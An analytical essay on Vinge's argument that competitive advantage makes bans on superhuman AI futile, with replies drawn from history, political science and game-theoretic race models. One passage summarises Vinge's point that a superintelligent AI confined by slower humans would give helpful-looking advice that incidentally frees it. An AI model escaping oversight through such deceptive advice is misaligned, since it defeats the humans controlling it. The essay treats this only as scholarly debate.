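# Can technological progress be halted? Vinge's argument from competitive advantage and the replies to it

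## Vinge's argument and its premises

According to the argument from competitive advantage, people cannot stop a powerful technology by forbidding it. Whoever has the technology gains so much over rivals, in wealth, arms or standing, that a law against it only leaves the gain to somebody else. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, put the argument in this form in 1993, writing about the creation of minds more intelligent than human ones. John von Neumann had made a related argument about technology in general in 1955, and in 2002 Gregory Stock argued, for partly different reasons, that nobody can stop human genetic enhancement either.

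Critics reply that governments and scientists have held back from tempting technologies before. Much of the disagreement comes from different meanings of "stop". Ending a technology's development everywhere and permanently is much harder than delaying it for ten years, and people who can do neither may still be able to influence what form the technology takes.

### The 1993 paper

Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) opens by predicting that people will have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era will end shortly afterwards. Vinge added that he would be surprised if such intelligence were created before 2005 or after 2030. He taught mathematics at San Diego State University and won Hugo Awards for his fiction. He wrote the paper for VISION-21, a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center and the Ohio Aerospace Institute sponsored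 in March 1993.

Vinge used "superhuman intelligence" to mean any mind that exceeds human intellect, whether built or enhanced. He reasoned that progress would speed up once such minds did the research, and that this progress would include creating still more intelligent minds in even less time. The statistician I. J. Good had described the same loop in the 1960s, reasoning that a machine that surpasses people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. Vinge called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the world would fail beyond it.

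He saw four ways to get there:

- Computers might become "awake" and superhumanly intelligent.
- Large computer networks, together with the people who use them, might do so as a whole.
- The link between people and computers might become so close that the users count as superhumanly intelligent.
- Biologists might find ways to improve the natural human intellect.

The first three depend largely on better computer hardware, and Vinge based his dates on the steady improvement of hardware over the preceding decades. Stock took up the fourth.

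Vinge called the work on networks and interfaces Intelligence Amplification, and he thought it very likely that this was a much easier route than building an intelligent machine from scratch. He also thought that most of the people doing this work did not recognise it as such. His examples include artificial limbs with connections to the nerves, software that helps groups reach decisions, and chess tournaments open to teams of a human and a computer. This makes a ban hard to draft, because a law against superhumanly intelligent computers would leave the other routes open, while a law against all four would apply to work in hospitals and ordinary offices.

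Vinge made his argument about bans in only a few sentences, under the heading "Can the Singularity be Avoided?". He wrote that if the Singularity can happen, it will, and that progress toward it would continue even if all the world's governments understood the threat and were in "deadly fear" of it. His reason was that the competitive advantage of every advance in automation, "economic, military, even artistic", is so compelling that laws or customs against such advances merely ensure "that someone else will get them first".

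By mentioning customs, Vinge extends the claim beyond legislation to voluntary self-denial. Vinge's *Technological Singularity* (1993), the slightly different version that *Whole Earth Review* printed that winter, has a shorter clause that refers only to "forbidding such things".

Vinge attributed a competitive advantage to "every advance", so his argument does not require anyone to want the Singularity. A company might buy a scheduling program because it wants better schedules, and an army might buy software because it wants its photographs analyzed faster. Vinge expected the last step toward the Singularity to come as a surprise, perhaps even to the researchers who took it, and he imagined them protesting that they had only been adjusting some parameters.

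The last step of the argument has a gap. Vinge denied that a superhumanly intelligent machine would be anybody's tool, any more than humans are the tools of rabbits, and he counted human extinction among the possible results. A machine that its owner cannot control gives the owner no advantage in the usual sense, so a government that knew a project would produce one would have no competitive reason to continue. Yet in his sentence about deadly fear, Vinge assumes that governments do understand the threat. The argument therefore needs another premise, either that nobody can tell beforehand which advance will produce superhuman intelligence, or that each government trusts itself, but not its rivals, to keep control. Vinge's remark about the surprised researchers comes close to the first premise, but he did not argue for the second.

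### Rules built into the machines

Vinge used the same premise again shortly afterward, against a proposal by K. Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for his writing on nanotechnology. Drexler agreed that superhuman machines were coming and posed a threat, but he argued that people could examine the machines' results safely by keeping them behind physical barriers or building rules into them.

Vinge rejected both physical barriers and rules, but only his argument against rules rests on competition. To argue against physical barriers, he asked the reader to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner would surely, over some years of their own time, come up with helpful-looking advice that would incidentally set them free. As for rules, he thought that any strict enough to be safe would make a machine clearly less able than one without them,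 so human competition would favour the more dangerous models.

This second use of the premise, unlike the first, assumes that safety rules make a machine less capable. If a rule reduces capability only slightly, or if buyers will pay more for a machine that obeys it, competition stops favouring the unrestricted model. But the second use does not require a foreign power or an outlaw, only two firms in one country whose customers are free to choose. That country's government could impose the same rules on both firms, but the argument would then return to its first form, because a rival abroad could still build the unrestricted version.

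The first use of the argument concerns whether superhuman machines will arrive at all, and the second concerns what they will be like when they do. If the second is sound, steering the technology is nearly as hopeless as stopping it.

### What Vinge conceded

Vinge allowed that the Singularity might be technically impossible. He cited the physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle, who had both argued against thinking machines. He also reported on a workshop held by the computer maker Thinking Machines Corporation in August 1992, where most participants put hardware as powerful as the human brain ten to forty years away. One minority thought that the largest computers of 1992 were already within a factor of a thousand of the brain. Another suspected that single neurons compute far more than generally believed, in which case computer hardware might fall short of the brain by a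 factor of as much as ten billion. If that last group was right, Vinge wrote, hardware progress would begin to level off in the early 2000s, nothing would ever "wake up", and people would probably look back on the period as a golden age and the end of progress. He still took the possibility seriously twelve years later. His *Talk for USENIX'05* (2005) includes a scenario in which hardware trends flatten out, and he named his novel *A Deepness in the Sky* as an illustration of it.

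This concession does not weaken the argument about bans, since an impossible technology does not need to be banned. It only makes explicit the condition in the claim that the Singularity will happen if it can.

His other concession is more damaging. He called the Singularity an inevitable consequence of human competitiveness and the possibilities in technology, but added that people set it off and have "the freedom to establish initial conditions", and so can make things go less badly than they might. He compared this to an avalanche, which a small thing can trigger, but he was not confident that anyone knew which small thing to choose. He had hoped to find that Intelligence Amplification was clearly safer than artificial intelligence, but was sure only that it deserved consideration and might give people more options. A reader of his draft had pointed out that amplifying individuals' intelligence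 creates a rather sinister elite.

Vinge's claim of inevitability covers the arrival of superhuman intelligence but leaves its form partly open. This is hard to reconcile with what he wrote about built-in rules, and he did not work out how the two positions fit together. If competition reliably favors the more dangerous model, early choices about safety should soon stop mattering. The positions are compatible only if some early choices last, for instance because the first route to succeed shapes what comes after it.

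### Bans on machines before Vinge

The idea of outlawing machines is much older than the computer. In June 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter under a pseudonym in *The Press*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. In the letter, titled "Darwin among the Machines", he asked what creature would succeed humans as the ruler of the earth, concluded that it would be the machine, and called on everyone who wished humanity well to destroy machines of every sort. It was the first part he wrote of his novel *Erewhon* (1872), a satire about a hidden country whose people have followed this advice. Pessimists Archive's *A Warning About AI from 1863 (!)* reproduces the letter.

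Butler wrote *Erewhon* partly to mock colonial enterprise, but its plot also illustrates Vinge's point well, because a ban on technology that everyone in a country obeys does not restrain people outside it. About four hundred years before the story begins, a professor persuades the Erewhonians that machines will one day supplant the human race. They destroy all machinery that has not been in use for more than 271 years and forbid further invention. The ban succeeds within the country, and by the time the narrator arrives with a watch, violations are so rare that the law treats him leniently. He escapes, and at the end of the book he invites the public to invest in a scheme to return with a gunboat and carry the inhabitants off to the sugar plantations of Queensland. He explains that their resistance would be easy to overcome, since they have no gunpowder.

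When Vinge mentioned stories of laws against thinking machines, he cited Frank Herbert's *Dune*, a 1960s novel set in a galactic empire that has outlawed computers. The empire's people once revolted against their thinking machines in what Herbert called the Butlerian Jihad, whose main commandment forbids making a machine in the likeness of the human mind. Tim O'Reilly's *Frank Herbert* describes how people went through specialised training to do the computers' work instead. Herbert's ban differs from Butler's in two ways that matter for competition. It extends across the empire, and it comes with a substitute, so those who obey it give up less. Vinge mentioned the story only to contrast it with what he took to be the facts.

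The nearest thing to a forerunner of Vinge's argument is the essay *Can We Survive Technology?* (von Neumann, 1955). Von Neumann was one of the founders of game theory, the mathematical study of strategy, and a pioneer of the modern computer, and by 1955 he was a member of the United States Atomic Energy Commission. That year *Fortune* magazine asked a number of prominent people to describe America in 1980. Most of them foresaw a fabulous future, according to The Free Press, but von Neumann foresaw a crisis. He argued that technology now affected the whole earth, while the political units that had to manage those effects were as small as ever. Vinge quoted von Neumann's remark about an approaching "singularity" at second hand, but he did not list this essay among his sources.

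Before offering a remedy of his own, von Neumann dismissed the idea of suppressing particular dangerous technologies. He gave several reasons, and refuting one would not necessarily refute the others.

He wrote that the branches of technology and their underlying sciences are so intertwined that, in the long run, only ending all technological progress would prevent the harmful kinds. Useful and harmful techniques also lie too close together to separate. As evidence, he noted that efforts to keep military science secret and apart from open science had, in his experience, succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. The closeness of useful and harmful techniques, together with the military uses of the latter, puts "a competitive premium on infringement", so a ban would have to be worldwide. But any authority powerful and perfect enough to enforce one could exist only if the world had already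 solved its international problems. He thought the most important obstacle was cultural, because forbidding invention goes against the whole ethos of the industrial age. He could imagine people accepting a ban only after the disasters they feared had already happened.

In the passage on infringement, von Neumann makes Vinge's argument and adds a step. He saw that a worldwide ban would solve the problem of competition, so he asked who could enforce one. Vinge did not take this step. The cultural reason has no counterpart in Vinge. It describes an attitude, and von Neumann concedes in his remark about disasters that this attitude can change.

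His record as a forecaster is another reason for some caution. In the same essay he predicted that people would probably intervene in the climate within a few decades, on a scale difficult to imagine, and he thought they would exploit such powers as soon as they had them. Seventy years later, no government has tried to intervene on that scale. It is hard to tell whether governments are showing restraint or are only uncertain about the results.

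Von Neumann's preferred remedy was to eliminate war as a means of national policy, but he doubted this would happen soon, so he fell back on patience and a long series of small, correct decisions. His view is hard to reconcile with differential technological development, the later idea of slowing dangerous technologies while speeding up protective ones, because he did not believe anyone could tell the two apart for long.

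### The argument as numbered premises

With the missing steps filled in, Vinge's argument runs as follows.

1. Every advance in automation gives those who have it an advantage over those who lack it.
2. For at least one actor able to make the advance, that advantage outweighs the fear of where it leads.
3. A ban binds only those who accept it.
4. Those who accept the ban cannot find the defectors (the actors who develop the technology while others hold back), or cannot stop them.
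5. Therefore a ban changes who is first to have the technology, and does not change whether anyone has it.

Vinge asserted the first two premises and the conclusion. He left the third and fourth unstated, perhaps because they seemed too obvious to mention, but the conclusion does not follow without them. If the parties to a ban could find every defector in time and had the power to stop them, the ban would hold however strong the temptation to defect.

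Because the second premise requires only "at least one actor", examples of governments or companies that held back do not refute it, as long as one capable actor goes ahead. This makes the premise easier to defend than Vinge's own phrasing, but it is also harder to defend in one respect, because the actor must be able to build the technology. Many states that might like to have a superhuman machine lack the money, engineers or hardware to build one. The argument's strength for a given technology therefore depends heavily on how many actors could develop it, a number that Vinge never discussed.

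The conclusion also contains no date. Assessing it requires some distinctions that Vinge did not draw. A *halt* stops the development of a technology everywhere and for good. A *delay* makes the technology arrive later than it otherwise would. A *ban* is a means to either outcome, a law or treaty that forbids developing or using the technology in one country or in all of them. A *moratorium* is a ban with an end date or a condition for lifting it. *Restraint* is the broadest term. It covers any decision not to develop or use a technology that one could pursue, whether or not a law requires it, so it includes the customs that Vinge mentioned.

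Vinge argued that bans and restraint cannot halt technological progress, but even if he is right, they may still delay it. If the leading developer gives up a technology and its nearest rival is five years behind, somebody else will get it first, as Vinge said, but may get it five years later than the leader would have. Even von Neumann, who thought suppression hopeless, noted that a gain of a few years may be important in military secrecy. He objected that keeping harmful technologies apart from useful ones would have to succeed permanently.

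A ban that fails to halt a technology can still delay it for years. Suppose ten actors able to develop a technology are parties to a ban that nobody enforces, and each has a 1 percent chance of breaking it in any given year, independently of the others. The chance that all ten comply is about 90 percent for one year (0.99 to the tenth power) and about 5 percent for thirty years (0.99 to the three-hundredth power). The ban would almost certainly fail to halt the technology, but the first breach would come after about ten years on average, and the defector would still need time to finish the work. With fifty actors, the average wait for the first breach falls to about two and a half years. These figures are invented, and the assumption of independence is surely wrong, since one breach, or the suspicion of one, would tempt the others. The ban would therefore collapse faster after the first breach,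 but that breach would come earlier only if suspicion preceded it.

The number of countries a ban covers matters just as much. When one country bans a technology alone, Vinge's argument is close to its strongest. Developers elsewhere have agreed to nothing and break no law, so they don't need to hide. The argument hardly needs the fourth premise here, since the country with the ban can usually see what they are doing but has no right to interfere. The conclusion follows if even one outsider is willing and able to develop the technology. Unless the country persuades or coerces the others, it can at most delay the technology by not working on it.

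If every country accepts a ban, "someone else" can no longer be a foreign rival acting lawfully. It has to be a government that breaks its promise, or a company or laboratory that evades its own government, and either must work in secret or in open defiance of everyone else. The argument then depends almost entirely on the fourth premise rather than the third. Vinge addressed this case only in his sentence about all the governments of the world being in deadly fear, which states that progress would continue but does not explain how defectors would escape governments that frightened. Von Neumann did give a reason, but he considered enforcement only by a single world authority, not by states inspecting one another under a treaty.

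## How competition between states drives the adoption of technology

Vinge gave no evidence for his first premise, that every advance in automation gives those who have it an advantage. Political scientists have since tested a similar claim, that fear of falling behind other states leads governments to adopt technologies they would otherwise block or neglect. The evidence for this claim is fairly good, but most of it concerns technologies that already existed and that few people feared.

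### Dafoe's version of technological determinism

Technological determinism is the view that technology follows its own course and shapes societies more than they shape it. Scholars mostly use the term to criticise one another. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in 2025 that his department at Cornell had treated it as a straw man that nobody seriously defended.

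Earlier writers such as Lewis Mumford and Jacques Ellul wrote about "the Machine" and *la technique*, respectively, almost as if they were agents with aims. A later generation, the social constructivists, closely studied how particular inventions developed. They found people with rival interests and ideas, and many dead ends, and concluded that the design of the bicycle or the aeroplane was not predetermined.

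Dafoe thinks the answer depends on the scale of the study. Researchers who study single decisions tend to find that people had a choice, while those who study centuries tend to find patterns, such as faster transport and rising energy use, that nobody's decisions seem to explain. He compares the determinist to an observer who notices that the tides follow the moon but doesn't know how the moon could move water. In his view, critics would be wrong to dismiss the pattern, but determinists still have to explain what causes it.

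Dafoe calls his own mechanism military-economic adaptationism. Technology only opens a door, he says, and "it's military–economic competition that forces us through". People choose which technologies to use, but they need resources to keep up their way of life, and neighbouring groups compete for those resources. Once one group uses a technology to grow richer or better armed, the others come under pressure to adopt it too, and those that refuse tend to lose resources to those that have it. People can therefore choose quite freely over a few years, even though the range of societies that survive narrows over centuries.

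His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, asked whether Britain, which has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, really designs its cities out of fear of invasion. Dafoe conceded that military competition has declined a lot in the modern era, but he thought warnings about losing ground to an adversary still influence domestic politics in almost every country. He also cited the historian Thomas Hughes on British electricity. Britain kept its local power stations, which suited its ideas about local democracy, until the extra cost became excessive, and then moved toward a national grid. Dafoe added that a wartime crisis often drives such changes.

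People can also respond to competition before it hurts them. Just as aircraft designers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its flaws before a plane crashes, governments may reform because they expect a defeat. This explains how rare wars could influence ordinary decisions. But because the pressure comes partly from forecasts, which may be wrong, a government may rush to adopt a technology that no rival would ever have forced on it.

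The mechanism is narrower than Vinge's premise. It applies to technologies that make their users richer or stronger, so it doesn't support his remark that even artistic advantages are compelling. It also doesn't favour technologies that ruin their users. In his doctoral thesis, Dafoe put environmental limits above military and economic competition, because a society can beat its rivals and still destroy the resources it depends on. The same would apply to a machine that its owners could not control. But such selection eliminates a bad choice only after somebody has made it, which is little help if every rival has made it too.

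### Japan and China under similar pressure

Dafoe's main case is Japan, whose Tokugawa rulers kept the country largely closed for some two centuries and even let firearms fall out of use. In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with American steamships to open the country to trade. He showed what his cannon could do to the shore, handed out white flags for the Japanese to raise when they wanted a bombardment to end, and said he would return with more ships. After fifteen years of upheaval, a new government came to power in the Meiji Restoration and sent people abroad to learn all they could about Western industry. Dafoe argues that Japan's earlier choice had lasted for as long as stronger countries left Japan alone. Wiblin added that the sea had protected the country, and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had much less freedom to fall behind.

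Qing China faced much the same pressure as Japan but did far less in response, and Haym and Motin (2025) ask why in *Best Practices and Elite Belief*. China had the better start, with a large, wealthy population and a bureaucracy that reached deeper into society than Japan's. Haym and Motin think both governments should have understood by 1860 that they now belonged to the same international system as the European powers. Japan defeated Russia in 1905, while China's central government collapsed a few years later.

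Haym and Motin attribute this to embeddedness, their term for how firmly a state's old practices are rooted in it. In a country that has dominated its region for centuries, leaders expect any setback to pass, and officials and interest groups benefit from the existing order, while a country that has long been weak has less to defend. Haym and Motin argue that a state reforms quickly only if its leaders believe in the new practices and its elite unites behind them. With only one of these conditions, a state gets limited reform or none, and with neither it declines or falls apart. Japan had lived in China's shadow for centuries, so its leaders and officials were more willing to believe that foreigners did things better.

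This explanation fits the two cases, but Haym and Motin built it knowing how both had turned out. They also admit that they can hardly separate the beliefs of leaders from the cohesion of elites, since embeddedness affects both. The comparison does show that competition doesn't force states to adopt technology by any particular time. A major power went without the technology and organisation of its rivals for decades, and suffered terribly for it. This delay hardly counts as restraint, because most of those involved were defending old habits and interests and had no particular wish to spare the world a dangerous technology.

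Dafoe's mechanism also risks explaining too much, since a defender can count both Japan's reforms and China's collapse as confirmation, even though Japan adopted the technology and China did not. Evidence against the mechanism would be a society that refused a powerful technology for a long time, within easy reach of stronger rivals, and lost little by it. Two countries cannot show how common such cases are.

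### Two centuries of data

Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, used a much larger sample, which covered twenty technologies, including railways, telephones, tractors and electricity, in nearly 160 countries between 1820 and 2008. They asked why many countries adopt many technologies quickly in some periods and slowly in others. Most countries get nearly all their technology from abroad, and almost everywhere people who stand to lose from it ask the government to keep it out. Milner and Solstad argue that governments overrule these people more often when the outside world looks threatening.

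They first worked this out in a formal model. A government decides how much to support a new technology on a scale from 0 to 1, where low values mean that it actively blocks the technology. Firms that would lose business offer money or political support for blocking it, and consumers who would gain offer the same for allowing it. Then, with probability *p*, the country gets into a dispute with another state, whose strength is drawn at random from a range whose width depends on a parameter γ. If the two states are close in strength, both escalate and either may win. If they are far apart, the weaker one backs down. Technology makes a country stronger, and losing a dispute harms everyone in the country, including the firms.

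Milner and Solstad measure competition by the ratio *p*/γ, since disputes matter more when they are likely and when states are evenly matched. In their model, the security a country gains from slightly more support for the technology is proportional to this ratio, so a higher ratio gives the government more reason to let the technology in. Firms also fear defeat, so as the ratio rises they will pay less to keep the technology out. Both effects increase government support for the technology.

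In the model, technology always strengthens the country that adopts it. The model leaves out technologies that endanger their users, so it has no bearing on Vinge's sentence about governments in deadly fear.

In their historical test, Milner and Solstad measured competition by the concentration of power among states. They averaged each state's share of the world total of six resources: population, urban population, military spending, military personnel, iron and steel production, and energy consumption. They then combined these averages into an index that equals 0 when all states are equally powerful and 1 when a single state has everything, so a low value means strong competition. The index ranged from 0.22 to 0.42 over the period, and years with low values also had more wars and more military spending.

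The other side of their equation was the yearly growth in each technology's use per person, measured in units such as kilometres of railway or numbers of telephones. They dropped a technology once its use began to fall in the country that used it most, so that a country sending fewer telegrams after the telephone arrived would not count as backward.

The main model has 82,567 observations, each for one technology in one country in one year, and its coefficient on concentration is -0.336. If concentration fell by one standard deviation, from its mean of 0.28 to 0.24, the use of a technology would grow about 1.34 percentage points faster each year (0.04 × 0.336). At average concentration, use grows by 4.26 percent a year, so the new rate would be about 5.6 percent, some 31 percent faster. Use per person would then double in a little over twelve years instead of a little over sixteen. A rise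 of 0.04 in concentration would lower the growth rate to about 2.9 percent and lengthen the doubling time to roughly twenty-four years, so weaker competition of that size would slow the spread of technology but not end it.

The number of observations makes the result look more certain than it is. Concentration has one value for the whole world each year, so the 82,567 observations share fewer than 200 values of it. Milner and Solstad therefore repeated the test with one observation per year, 188 in all. The coefficient was almost the same, at -0.352, and concentration alone accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in the worldwide pace of adoption. Consecutive years resemble each other, so even 188 overstates the independent evidence, but models designed for slowly changing series also supported the finding.

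The effect could also run the other way, since countries that adopt technology early become powerful and so change the distribution of power. Two of the six resources in the index, steel production and energy use, depend directly on technology, but when Milner and Solstad removed them, the effect was slightly larger. They also found that past changes in concentration help to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse. This shows that the changes in concentration came first, though something else could have caused both.

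If governments adopt technology to withstand their rivals, competition should have less effect on the adoption of technologies that are no use in a conflict. Milner and Solstad judged televisions and cash machines the least useful of their twenty technologies, and the effect grew by about 20 percent when they left these two out.

### Why neighbours make suppression pay less

In the same data, a country adopts a technology faster when nearby countries already use it. Milner and Solstad suggest that neighbours' use of a technology weakens the case for keeping it out. For example, a government might ban power looms to protect its hand weavers. The ban protects them as long as no nearby country has power looms. Once a neighbour does, its cheap cloth comes across the border, legally or otherwise, and the weavers lose their customers anyway. They then have less reason to lobby for the ban, and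 the government gains less by keeping it.

This is only their hypothesis. Countries also learn from their neighbours and buy equipment from them, which would produce the same pattern without any change in lobbying. But they also found that countries responded more strongly to their neighbours' adoption when power was less concentrated, which imitation alone would not obviously explain.

If the hypothesis is correct, it also gives advocates of restraint some support. Suppressing a technology benefits a state as long as its neighbours suppress it too. A ban that several states adopt together, before any of them uses the technology, therefore faces less pressure than one that a single state tries to keep after the others have started using it.

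Milner and Solstad's own example is Swedish railways. By 1853 the Swedish parliament had been refusing to fund railways for more than 25 years, and private schemes had failed. Opponents warned that railways might spread cholera, and large landowners feared that industrialisation would weaken their political position. After the Crimean War broke out, Johan August Gripenstedt, later the finance minister, compared railways to fortifications in a speech to parliament, and the state soon agreed to build the lines. By the early 1870s Sweden was spending almost 15 percent of government revenue on railway construction.

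The war changed Swedish politicians' minds about railways, even though the first worries in Stockholm were about its indirect consequences rather than an attack on Sweden. The politicians had known for years that railways could move troops, so the change did not come from a new discovery. Rivalry between states eventually led Sweden to adopt railways, as Vinge would expect, but domestic opposition had delayed an available and plainly useful technology for about twenty-five years.

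### What the data leave out

Vinge's argument depends on technologies being invented as well as adopted. Milner and Solstad mainly studied adoption, but they also looked briefly at invention. They found no relation between the concentration of power and when their twenty technologies were invented. Twenty inventions are too few to establish much, but the finding doesn't support the idea that rivalry between states speeds up invention.

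The main model, whose variables include war, civil war, democracy and the distance to other users, accounts for about 9 percent of the variation in yearly adoption. Whether a country adopts a given technology in a given year therefore depends mostly on factors outside the model. This is compatible with Dafoe's view that the pattern appears at large scale. The higher figure in the worldwide test, 40 percent, also fits his view, but it is weak evidence for his mechanism in particular, because averaging over many countries removes local accidents whatever the underlying cause.

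Domestic lobbies explain much of the rest. Milner and Solstad cite an estimate by the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn that lobbying accounts for half of the observed variation in how technologies spread. These lobbies defend their incomes, and their success shows that governments can obstruct a technology for a long time when enough powerful people want them to. It is unclear whether fear of a technology could move people as reliably as the loss of income does.

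The sample also consists almost entirely of technologies that people were glad to have. Tractors and telephones put some people out of work, but no government thought they might end civilisation, and a country that was wrong to adopt them could reverse the decision later. The results therefore provide a good deal of evidence about Vinge's first premise, for technologies that are useful in ordinary ways, but very little about his second, that for at least one capable actor the advantage outweighs the fear.

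Milner and Solstad doubt that their theory fits cutting-edge technology, such as missile guidance or the equipment used to build chip-making machines, because its owners may refuse to share it. When a few states hold most of the power, they can more easily agree to withhold a technology from everybody else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did when they worked together during the Cold War to limit the spread of nuclear technology. When more states are powerful, each has more to gain by selling technology, including to its enemies' enemies. Vinge's argument concerned technology at the frontier, where often only a few actors are capable, so the owners' willingness to share may matter more than others' eagerness to adopt.

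### Having a technology first and using it widely

Vinge wrote that a ban merely lets someone else get an advance first. Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues that being first matters less to national power than most people suppose. His 2024 book is about general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine and electricity, which have uses in most parts of an economy and keep improving. In his account, the country that spreads such a technology through its whole economy gains the most, wherever it was invented.

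*Jeffrey Ding's Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (Drezner, Wei and colleagues, 2025) reviews Ding's historical cases. Britain led the first industrial revolution because it had many engineers who could put machinery to use across different trades. Germany had the better chemists in the late nineteenth century, but the United States pulled ahead by spreading machine tools and interchangeable parts through its factories. In the 1980s Japanese firms dominated consumer electronics, and many expected Japan to overtake the United States, but American businesses adopted computers more widely and quickly, and Japan never caught up. Ding attributes these differences mainly to training, from the night lectures of British mechanics' institutes to American degrees in computer science.

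David Kang objects that Japan was too small to overtake the United States whatever it did with computers. Ding replies that Japan was a real challenger, since by the early 1990s its total output had reached 71 percent of the American figure and its output per person about 85 percent. Daniel Drezner raises a harder objection, that the theory explains the past better than it guides a government, because the benefits of a general technology arrive decades after the invention and nobody can be sure beforehand which inventions will prove general. Ding points to attempts to identify such technologies early from the vocabulary of patents, but accepts that no method is precise. Xinyue Wei and Etel Solingen think he neglects the international setting, and they ask whether diffusion follows from a state's ambitions abroad instead of causing its rise. Milner and Solstad's results suggest that diffusion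 does follow from such ambitions, at least in part.

Ding and Dafoe (2023), in *Engines of power*, extend the argument to armed forces, using electricity as their example. A general-purpose technology has broad military effects that arrive slowly, and these favour armed forces that can draw on a strong civilian industry in that technology. A military that waits for others to make the first breakthrough may therefore lose little if its country's industry keeps up.

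For technologies of this kind, Ding's argument implies that being "first" matters less than Vinge assumed. A government that lets a rival make the discovery can still come out ahead if it adopts the result well, and a lag of decades gives it time to notice that it is falling behind. A ban on frontier research would therefore harm its competitive position less than Vinge assumed. A lasting ban on *using* the technology would do more harm, since Ding attributes the advantage to wide use. This assumes that latecomers can obtain the technology. Being first still matters if the discoverer can keep it secret or refuse to sell it.

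Superhuman intelligence might be an exception for another reason. If it sped up research as Vinge expected, its owner could extend a small lead while a rival was still retraining its engineers. Wei and Solingen raise a milder version of this possibility when they ask whether artificial intelligence, unlike earlier general technologies, replaces workers so quickly that it could drive its own diffusion. If so, the long delay that lets states wait without losing much might shrink or disappear.

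Governments may not share Ding's view. He complains that American policymakers focus so much on keeping the latest advances in artificial intelligence from leaking to China that they neglect the training that would spread the technology's use at home. A government that believes it must be first will resist a ban even if that belief is false, so Ding's argument weakens Vinge's only to the extent that governments accept it.

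## When rivalry forces a race and when it does not

Vinge's second premise is that, for at least one capable actor, the advantage of going ahead outweighs the fear of where it leads. The spread of railways and telephones is little evidence for or against this, but game theorists have modeled what rivals would do if a prize were both valuable and dangerous. Their models show how large the danger must be, and what each side must believe about the other, before holding back becomes the better choice, though they are not evidence of how governments behave.

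### A prize that may destroy both sides

In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), Katja Grace compared three simple games. Grace works at AI Impacts, which researches the future of artificial intelligence.

She starts with an ordinary arms race, in which two sides decide whether to build weapons. Building costs 1 unit, and a side that builds alone takes everything the other side owns, worth 10 units. The lone builder gains 9, and the other side loses 10. If both build, neither can take anything and each loses the 1 unit it spent. Each side does better by building, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither built than if both did. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and people usually have it in mind when they say that rivalry makes restraint impossible.

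In her "suicide race", if either side builds, both lose everything they own (10 each). A builder also loses the 1 unit it spent, so neither side has a reason to build, even if the other is building.

Few people think advanced AI would certainly kill everyone, so Grace combined the two games. If anybody builds, there is a probability *p* of a disaster in which each side loses 10 units. If there is no disaster, both survive, and a lone builder takes the other side's 10 units as before. She worked out the payoffs only for *p* = 0.5, but her rules give the expected payoffs for any *p*. Each cell below lists side A's payoff and then side B's.

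| | B builds | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| **A builds** | −1 − 10*p*, −1 − 10*p* | 9 − 20*p*, −10 |
| **A holds back** | −10, 9 − 20*p* | 0, 0 |

Building reduces a side's payoff by 1. A side that builds alone also gains 10 with probability 1 − *p* and loses 10 with probability *p*, so its expected payoff is 9 − 20*p*. If both sides build, each also loses 10 with probability *p*. A side that holds back while its rival builds loses 10, either to the rival or to the disaster.

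If the rival holds back, building pays only when 9 − 20*p* is greater than 0, so *p* must be below 0.45. If the rival builds, building pays when −1 − 10*p* is greater than −10, so *p* must be below 0.9. This leaves three ranges:

- Below 0.45, building is always best, and the game is still a prisoner's dilemma.
- Between 0.45 and 0.9, each side does best by doing what the other does, which makes it a coordination game.
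- Above 0.9, holding back is always best.

In Grace's game, Vinge's governments in "deadly fear" would put *p* above 0.45. If they put it above 0.9, none would build. If it were between 0.45 and 0.9, they might race, or they might all hold back, and then none would gain by building while the others held back. In either case, Vinge's conclusion that progress would continue doesn't follow from the payoffs alone. He would also have to argue that the governments cannot trust one another.

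How much trust they need depends on *p*. If a side thinks its rival will build with probability *q*, building is the better choice when *q* is greater than 2 − 0.9/*p*. At *p* = 0.5 this threshold is 0.2, so building is better even if the side sees only a one-in-four chance that its rival will build. The threshold rises to 0.5 at *p* = 0.6 and to about 0.88 at *p* = 0.8. Rivals who think a disaster is as likely as not could therefore start a race out of fairly mild distrust, while rivals who think it more likely could tolerate a good deal of distrust without racing.

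### Whether a worse disaster deters anyone

Grace set the loss from disaster equal to the loss from defeat, but a government that fears extinction would probably consider disaster far worse. If disaster means a loss of *D* units instead of 10, a lone builder gains only when *p* is below 9/(10 + *D*). Raising *D* to 100 lowers the threshold from 0.45 to about 0.08, so a government can be in deadly fear of disaster while thinking it quite unlikely.

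*The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a philosophy teacher, reaches a similar formula that leaves out the cost of building. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, the race stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster reaches 10 percent. If disaster is 99 times as bad, the threshold is 1 percent. The harm of losing the race doesn't affect this threshold, because nobody loses if both sides hold back. The post notes that Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Elon Musk have put the risk at 10 percent or more, and concludes that by such estimates an agreement with China should be possible in game-theoretic terms.

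This conclusion depends heavily on who decides. One commenter objected that winning might be as good as disaster would be bad, since the winner could shape the whole future. In that case, the threshold rises to 50 percent, and a leader who estimates the risk at 10 percent is still in a prisoner's dilemma. The commenter added that a leader who expects to die of old age might personally gain enormously from getting superintelligence soon.

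The upper threshold, by contrast, stays at 0.9 however large *D* becomes. Once the rival is building, the disaster threatens both sides whether or not the other one builds too, so its size drops out of the comparison. The finance scholar Tan (2025) bases perhaps the best recent defence of Vinge's side on this point, in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*. Tan considers two states that are each close to deploying a superhuman AI. Deployment costs *I*. With probability π the AI is safe and worth *V*; otherwise each state loses *D*. In the pure winner-takes-all case, the state that deploys first expects π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*, and the other expects −(1 − π)*D*. The expected loss from disaster appears in both expressions, so being first is better whenever π*V* is greater than *I*.

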